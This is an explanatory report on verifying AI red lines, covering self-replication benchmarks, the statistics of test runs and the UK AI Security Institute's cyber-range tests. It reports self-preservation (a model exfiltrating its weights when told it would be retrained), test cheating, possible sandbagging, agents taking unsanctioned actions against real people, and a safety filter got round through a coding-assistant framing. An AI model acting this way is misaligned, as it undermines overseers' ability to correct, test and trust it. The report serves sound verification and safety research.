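# Checking compliance with AI red lines: an international technical body and the network of AI safety institutes

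## What AI red lines are and why a body to check them has been proposed

An AI red line is a limit, without exceptions, on what artificial intelligence systems may do or be capable of, or on what people may do when building or using them. Scientists from China and the West published a first list in 2024, and a year later a campaign with hundreds of prominent signatories asked governments to agree on such limits internationally. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification of them, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). There is not yet an international agreement on red lines, or an organisation that could check compliance with one.

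The proposals all refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and to developers, the companies or state organisations that train them. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold, because the boundary moves as the technology does. California's law on frontier AI is instead based on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. It sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). This threshold is much easier to check than whether a model is among the "most capable", but it will miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

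An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards are measures the developer takes to restrict the use of a model's abilities, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests or filters that block certain answers.

### Four kinds of limit

Some red lines limit a system's behaviour. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives the example of a system that must refuse every request for help with biological weapons, even when the user tries to trick it into answering (a jailbreak). Other red lines forbid a capability. The scientists' list of 2024 includes the rule that no AI system must be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help.

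Limits on use bind people and organisations rather than machines. The standard example is nuclear launch. The campaign site *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (in English, the Global Call for AI Red Lines) notes that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A limit on development forbids a way of building AI, whatever the finished product is like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement of this kind, under which the parties would ban large-scale training and restrict research that contributes to frontier AI.

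The campaign site blurs the difference between behaviour and capability by describing limits on "AI behaviors" as limits on what systems can do. A model that could walk a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen but reliably refuses would comply with a limit on behaviour while violating one on capability. Someone who questions it through the ordinary product will see the refusals but learn little about that capability. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about biological weapons and have different tests in mind.

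Lawmakers have mostly written limits on use. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They argue that this delays enforcement until harm has occurred. Limits on use are also hard to agree on. In November 2026, countries extended UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, then in their fourteenth year by one campaigner's count, for two more years without committing to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A technical body would also have less to contribute to checking limits on use, because whether an army let a machine choose its targets depends mainly on what the army did. For the other three kinds of limit, the body could test a model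 or inspect a data centre.

### From Beijing to the Global Call

The scientists' list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Participants in the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On the second day, they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials responded enthusiastically.

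The text itself, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five entries. Besides unapproved copying and self-improvement, it rules out systems that

- take actions to increase their own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
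- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other lines.

The red line on deception differs from the other four because checks on those four depend on it. If a model can fool its testers, good results on those checks provide very little evidence that it complies.

The Beijing statement also outlined how states might enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules up to standard. Developers would bear the burden of showing convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. The idea of outsiders directly testing another country's models came later and is more intrusive than auditing its regulations.

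Governments and companies adopted a milder version of red lines at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Several have since published safety frameworks that include thresholds, but the thresholds remain largely qualitative, and each company sets its own.

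In September 2024 the Dialogues met in Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes only limited testing for models below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability which suggests that a model may be getting close to a red line. Above it, the developer would have to give its national authority a safety case, which is a quantitative argument that the system's design is safe, strong enough to convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would have access to the staff, systems and records they need to test the developer's claims. The participants also called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, and for research into how one state could check another's safety claims.

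The Global Call for AI Red Lines was a public campaign, unlike the earlier statements by a few dozen specialists. It was launched on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. Two of its lead organisers come from the non-profit groups the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 200 individuals and 50 organisations signed at the start, and the campaign's site has since listed over 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton, former heads of state and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A few senior people at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as individuals. Among the large developers, the Chinese company Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

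The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a short text whose central sentence, in the English version, is "An international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines is necessary". The signatories want governments to reach that agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text does not commit the signatories to any particular red line, and the organisers leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That probably helped to gather signatures, but most of the hard work still has to be done. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year".

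The campaign site describes three layers of enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving. National governments would write the treaty into their own law, license advanced systems and punish violations. Finally, an international technical verification body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop standard auditing protocols and "independently verify that AI systems from any company or country comply".

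For this third layer, the campaign's organisers name the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as others often do, and consider it "well-positioned to play a role". Governments set up the network in 2024 to link their national AI safety institutes and similar offices. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Verification and its neighbours

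Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as increasing confidence that the other side is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Proposals tend to combine verification with three other tasks.

Suppose that states agree to keep any model off the market if it gives serious help with biological weapons. This requires standard-setting, which means deciding what counts as serious help, which test measures it and what the pass mark is. It may also involve monitoring, which means watching models continuously after release and collecting reports of incidents. Verification establishes whether a given developer's model passed the test and whether the model on the market is the one that was tested. If the model did not pass, one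 or more governments may take enforcement action by fining the developer, shutting the service down or imposing sanctions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, deals with checking compliance and leaves aside both enforcement and whether a rule is any good. It notes that nuclear arms control also separates checking from enforcement, with the IAEA checking and states responding. Even if an inspector established beyond doubt that a model used fewer than X operations in training, or scored below Y on a risk test, the world might be no safer if X and Y were the wrong things to limit.

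The best-known proposals give several jobs to one body. The Call's verification body would write the auditing protocols as well as apply them. The body in the Venice statement would begin by coordinating registration and disclosure, and might later set standards and use verification to enforce them. A September 2026 joint statement by more than 20 political leaders, described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, asks UN member states to explore a single institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together once a system passes an agreed level of capability. There may be good political reasons to combine these jobs, but they need different powers. Scientists can write an excellent test protocol without the right to enter anyone's premises, and Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost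 every evaluation body in their sample without any power to act on its findings.

### Why rivals want proof before restraint

States have signed security agreements without any inspectorate, and some of those compared in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) relied on voluntary compliance. The usual argument that AI needs more than this starts from what happens to a state that holds back alone.

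Baker and colleagues describe an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer were careless. If one country takes expensive precautions and its rival does not, the careful country weakens its own industry and still faces the danger, because the rival's system is just as useful to terrorists. They observe that lawmakers in the United States and China already appear to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

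A rival's promise is not enough. Courts and police enforce domestic law, but as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, no outside authority can force states to comply with agreements between them, and arms control agreements depend mostly on reciprocity, with each side complying as long as the other does. Reciprocity only works on violations that the other side can see.

Suppose a state gains G by breaking the agreement unnoticed, loses L if the others find out and respond, and has a probability p of being found out. The state benefits on average from cheating whenever (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. If the loss would be three times the gain, cheating is worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery is below one in four. Nobody knows the real values for AI, and a government convinced that the first country to build some system will dominate the rest may put G so high that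 no realistic chance of discovery would deter it. Inspectors can still raise p, and they may be able to deter cheating without making discovery certain.

Even when no state is cheating, one that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and start a secret programme to avoid being left behind. Verification is therefore useful to honest states too, because it lets them prove that they are complying.

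With AI, the chance of discovery is low to begin with, because operators can hide data centres or spread the chips over many sites. Even if inspectors find a data centre, it looks much the same whether its chips are serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Testing the products that companies sell would not be enough either. Baker and colleagues note that such tests would miss everything a state or company runs in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and give a well-behaved answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Call's organisers cite as a precedent, has the same weakness. Its verification body oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, but that total leaves out any stockpiles that states did not declare.

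Verification also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that careless inspection could leak trade secrets and state secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the inspecting. Some of the people who would be subject to the rules doubt that verification can work at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about red lines for AI that does AI research by itself, in which participants were divided on whether such limits are a good idea. One researcher at a frontier company expected "a nightmare to get people to verify that they are adhering to these rules". Another participant objected that a phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to measure, but that each step towards a concrete, measurable red line takes it further from the danger that made people want one.

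## Turning a red line into a claim that can be checked

Negotiators start with an outcome they want to prevent. Testers then choose a measurable indicator of that outcome, build tasks, set a threshold, choose a number of runs and fix a rule for turning scores into a decision. Each of these choices can move the test further from the danger the negotiators had in mind. Because models improve, the parties also need a procedure for changing the test. A ban on systems that can copy themselves to outside machines without authorisation is a useful example because unapproved copying is on the Beijing list and researchers have already tried to measure it.

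### What counts as a copy

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its expert council on AI, lists three properties of a good red line: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable, violations are obviously unacceptable, and the rule holds everywhere. A ban on self-replication looks like one of the article's clearer examples. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is harder to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge.

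The word "copy" still needs a more precise definition. A language model consists of its weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and the software that runs them. A model with access to a computer could copy that file to another machine and start it there. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes other routes. A model could write a program that trains a new model, teach a new model from its own output, or copy its weights and train the copy a little further. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tried wrote a program that trains a tiny network to reproduce the same program. Teaching a new model what a full-size model knows is still too expensive.

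A treaty that defined a copy as a file with identical weights would have a loophole, because a little extra training changes the weights and can leave the model's abilities mostly intact. Defining a copy as a model that can do substantially what the original can would close the loophole, but someone would then have to test the copy as well.

The words "itself" and "without authorisation" are also hard to apply. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a prepared server and set up a working model there. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Strictly speaking, that is not self-replication, though it takes much the same skills. The researchers had also told every model to do it, so in a sense they had authorised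 the copying. The experiment measured whether models can replicate, which is the right thing to measure for a ban on systems that *can* copy themselves, but it left open whether any would do so unasked.

### Scoring the whole chain or its parts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, scores models on the separate skills they would need to replicate themselves. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations of these skills, such as passing the identity checks for financial services or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

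Air and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests, but they also logged the earlier steps. In the 37 runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 did not refuse, it gained full control of the target every time, transferred the weights in 86% of runs and got the copy to respond in 16%. A verifier could honestly report any of these three figures, depending on which step the protocol uses as its indicator.

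Other groups use different criteria for replication, so a threshold written for one test would be meaningless on another. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades replication by levels, recorded success in 26 of 40 pairings of model and task. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, a fairly small model succeeded 70% of the time, but it had direct access to the target machine and did not need to break in.

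### What the tests have found so far

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

That 60% is an average over separate tasks, not the chance that a model would replicate. If replication took four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. In the actual tests, the best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing time, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI also simplified the tasks, whereas a real replicator would have to complete them in sequence and avoid detection. It judged models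 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. But AISI often could not train the models further and did not give them the largest possible computing budget, so its figures may understate what they could do.

Air and colleagues published later figures in May 2026. Their results for commercial models were as follows.

| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
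|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The most recent results come from Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they report that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the researchers expect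 them to catch up by the end of 2026.

How far this carries over to the real world is disputed. Each target in the experiment by Air and colleagues had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a typical company needs 10 days to detect an intrusion. Copying the small models that Zhou and Freeman studied would also be less conspicuous. These results are good evidence that leading models can complete the chain against weak, prepared targets, but they do not show how the models would fare against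 a well-defended network.

### Setting the threshold

No finite number of runs can show that a success rate is exactly zero, so the parties have to name a rate they will tolerate, even though the wording of the ban suggests a threshold of zero. A low rate may be less reassuring than it sounds. Software can easily repeat attempts, and a model that succeeds in 1% of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300.

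Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, so its success rate is 15% if refusals count as failures and 33% if they are left out. Testers should leave refusals out when they check a limit on capability, and count them as compliance when they check a limit on behaviour.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding in any one run. The chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

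p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model does not copy itself in any of n independent test runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of self-copying is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10 runs the bound is about 26%, so a model that can copy itself in a quarter of its attempts could still pass a ten-run test. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 runs without self-copying. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

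The 85 failures of GPT-5.1 put its success rate on this test below about 3.5%, if the runs were independent. That is fairly strong evidence, but a clean result like this applies only to the model tested and the test method used. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of the runs that it did not refuse.

AISI normally repeats each task ten times, but one of its own mishaps shows that ten runs can miss unsafe behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents (models that can act on a computer) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If every run carried that risk, a ten-run test would have missed the behaviour 43% of the time, and testers would have needed 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The runs covered several models, so the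 risk probably varied between them.

### Why 300 runs may be worth only 19

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on the same or similar tasks are not. If a task contains an obstacle the model cannot get past, the model will fail all 30 runs, and the last 29 failures add almost no information. Different tasks can share an obstacle too, especially when the same team built them with the same software. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, when the downloadable models failed at the copying stage, it was usually because transfers timed out or the model ran out of room in its working memory. A fault like that can spoil a whole series of runs and make a capable model look harmless.

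The standard statistical correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r to get the effective number, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs on the same task. With ten tasks, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1% to about 14%. The true correlation is unknown, and if every run fails, it can't be estimated from the results.

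AISI handles part of this problem. It calculates a success rate for each task and bases the margin of error on how much these rates differ, so ten repeats of one task are not counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. It still treats the tasks as independent of each other. The method is reasonable for plotting a trend, but it would fail in a red-line test if a model scored zero on every task, because the rates would not differ and the formula would give a margin of error of zero. With 11 tasks and ten repeats of each, the upper bound on the success rate after a clean result is between 3%, if all 110 runs are independent, and 24%, if repeats of a task always give the same result.

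Repeating a test is cheap. At the hardware rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 300 one-hour runs of their largest downloadable model would cost at most about $2,400. Tasks that differ from the old ones are much harder to get because experts have to design them, so a verification body should probably spend most of its testing budget on creating them.

### False alarms and missed breaches

A decision rule states which results count as a breach. Suppose the parties want to catch any model with a success rate of 1% or more, and agree that a model with a rate of 0.1% is acceptable. With independent runs, four possible rules would perform like this:

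| Rule | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate | Chance of flagging a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, no success allowed | 90% | 1% |
| 299 runs, no success allowed | 5% | 26% |
| 299 runs, one success allowed | 20% | 4% |
| 473 runs, one success allowed | 5% | 8% |

For a fixed number of runs, reducing missed violations increases false alarms, and vice versa. Only more runs can reduce both. If a test misses a model that can spread on its own, the consequences may be impossible to undo. False alarms also do damage, because governments will not keep submitting models to a test that regularly flags compliant ones. AISI examined more than 30 systems in its first two years. If all of them had a true rate of 0.1%, the second rule would have flagged about eight.

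The rule also has to limit retesting. A developer whose model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test could submit ten slightly altered versions, and the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%.

These calculations only cover errors due to chance. More runs won't correct systematic errors. Tasks that are too easy will still raise false alarms, and testers will still miss breaches if they fail to bring out a model's full ability or if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Whoever gives the final verdict needs to know both the score and how realistic the tasks were.

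### Keeping the test up to date

AISI's hacking tests show how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two newer models then solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated a reliable figure.

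A self-replication test would have the equivalent problem if every leading model succeeded against undefended targets, because the score would no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. Testers would then have to add defences. They would also have to include less powerful targets, because a test that uses only powerful servers would miss a model that spreads across cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Zhou and Freeman studied whether models could spread this way. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware.

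Revising the test can also be a way to weaken the rule, because harder tasks let more models pass. Two developers have already relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. The companies may have had good reasons, but models' measured ability to replicate was rising at the time. A treaty could guard against this by setting review dates and requiring testers to run the old and new versions of the test on the same models, so that everyone can see how much of a change in the score comes from the test.

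### Limits on capability against limits on behaviour

All four kinds of red line can apply to self-copying, but some are easier to check than others. A limit on capability is the easiest to test before release, because testers can create the conditions themselves. A limit on behaviour ("no system may copy itself without authorisation") covers every situation the system will ever run in, and testers can try only a few. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5% of trials. A behaviour rate measured in one setting may therefore be little help in predicting the rate in another.

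A limit on use would forbid people to release AI models that can spread themselves. According to the World Economic Forum paper, such rules would work through penalties for violations, but the penalties would come late if a model had already spread to many machines.

Some limits on development are easier to check than others. Inspectors can in principle count the compute used in a training run, but a ban on letting AI improve itself is much harder to define. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean fully automated AI research, with no human intervention needed. Companies are approaching that point gradually by handing more of the research to AI, and no test of the finished model would reveal how much they had handed over.

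Critics object that capability limits forbid useful systems. Moving large models between machines and starting them is routine work in the industry, and a good programming assistant should be able to do it. A strict ban would also have come too late. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, completed the whole chain in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

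The case against relying on behaviour is that safeguards fail. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, and users can remove the safety training from a downloadable model by training it further. In a milder example, the provider's filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 when Hintze asked it directly for a self-replicating program, but the model had written all the programs of that kind for his study while working as his coding assistant.

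For downloadable models, only a limit on capability offers much protection. A limit on behaviour can work for models that stay on the developer's own servers, if somebody keeps checking after release. Participants in the 2024 Venice dialogue combined the two limits by requiring a developer to prove that its system is safe once it reaches a capability threshold. Under such a rule, a false alarm leads to extra work instead of a ban, so the parties can accept a more sensitive test.

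### What the Athens session said about measurement

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how to define red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, held that year in London. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and included people from the national institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session without naming speakers, and presents the ideas as having notable support, not consensus.

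Many participants warned that red lines could be purely symbolic without enforceable technical verification. They noted that AI systems already help train other AI systems, so a limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary wherever it is set. They also doubted that tests could establish a model's real aims, because it might behave well under observation while pursuing something else in the background. Limits based on compute are weakened by more efficient methods, which let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

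Some of the red lines participants discussed don't require measuring a model's ability. One would bar advanced models from direct access to the hardware they run on and from large financial or cloud services. This is an attractive approach to self-copying because an inspector can check a model's permissions more easily than its skills. But participants pointed out that a capable model might find a way around the restriction or persuade a person to help it.

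Participants had the most trouble with manipulation. They could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation, and because the harm is often delayed and varies from person to person, it is hard to prove that an AI system caused it. Some proposed controlled studies comparing what people can do with and without AI help. Several others argued that the industry's insistence on "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could mean these harms are never addressed. Participants strongly agreed on compulsory testing by independent parties before release, and thought the national institutes could help set workable thresholds for self-improvement and for models that update their own weights.

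## Testing a model against a red line

The Beijing list rules out systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. AISI measures how close models are to this by having them attack simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In a range named The Last Ones, a model has to start by exploring a company's network and then take full control of it. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

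AISI was measuring an ability, not checking compliance, but a verification body would have to take most of the same steps. It would identify the exact model, switch off its safeguards, bring out its full ability, run the tasks in a sealed environment, score the runs, review the records and report the result.

### Identifying the model and switching off its safeguards

A model's name does not identify it precisely enough. Developers often keep training a model after announcing it, and its saved versions, called checkpoints, can differ in ability. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower. With so few attempts,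 some of the improvement may be luck. But a verifier who had cleared Claude Mythos Preview in April because it failed Cooling Tower would have been wrong about the May checkpoint, which had the same name.

Testers should take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The calculation is routine, but the developer has to let testers run it on the right file. Testers should also record which instructions, tools and safeguards came with the model.

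AISI tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) switched off, to find out what the model itself can do. This suits a limit on capability. To check a limit on behaviour, a verifier would have to repeat the tests with the filters on. Normally only the developer can supply a version without filters. Anyone who stole that version would have a powerful hacking tool, so the testers need secure computers that only a few people may use.

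### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model. Testers write instructions for the model, give it tools and put it inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it work through a long task step by step. They also limit how much text it can process, counted in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one).

The token budget strongly affects the results. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier hacking tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit. AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast frontier capabilities appear to be improving. A red line about what a model "can" do should therefore state a budget. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that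 its model failed with 10 million tokens, even though an attacker with more money could get it to succeed with 500 million.

Finding good instructions and tools takes people who know both the model and the field. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, and in 2024 it offered outsiders a bounty for new scaffolds. The developer's own engineers usually know the model best, so a verifier would want to start with their prompts and tools. But it could not rely on them alone, because a developer that wanted its model to do badly would withhold the best ones.

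### Building something to attack

AISI starts with a suite of narrow tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. In many of them, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a "flag". No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. These tasks test skills one at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of them over hours or days.

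The ranges test that combination, though The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The May figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a site that could not check it against AISI's page.

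| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
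| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI disclosed a flaw in the Zero Energy result. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had automatic defences but no security staff to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In the next version, AISI plans to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

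I think the result is strong evidence that both models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weak evidence about how they would get in.

A developer that disputed a verdict would look for this sort of mistake, so a verifier should have outsiders check each range before using it to reach a verdict.

### Scores, transcripts and the report

Zero Energy is easy to score because the model has to submit a scrambled form of an administrator's password, which is either correct or not. The Last Ones also measures partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If the test had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero despite completing half the steps on average.

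Testers also have to check how the model got its score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. If a model completes a task through a shortcut, counting the run as a success may overstate its hacking skill, but discarding the run may understate it, because the model might also have succeeded by the intended route.

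A failure can be just as misleading. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment. Its score suggested that it was bad at attacking that equipment, but the test showed very little about that skill.

The evidence for such judgements is in the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, far too many for a person to read. AISI has released software that searches transcripts and helps experts decide which parts to examine. If another AI model does the searching or grading, testers also have to check that model's reliability.

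The report then has to give enough detail for others to judge the result. Even AISI's published figures can be hard to compare. Mythos Preview's success rate on expert tasks is 73% in the April evaluation but 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5 that Digital Watch describes. Different tasks or settings could explain the gap, and in a dispute between governments the verifier would have to state in the report which of these differed. A verifier would probably need two versions of each report, because a full account of a successful attack could help other attackers.

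### What testing takes

Most of the expense is in preparing the test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dozen runs therefore cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000, much less than five months of work by even a small team.

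| Step | People and knowledge | Computing and facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Developer's staff, someone to keep the records | Very little computing |
| Switch off safeguards | Engineers who know the developer's filters | Computers protected against theft of the model |
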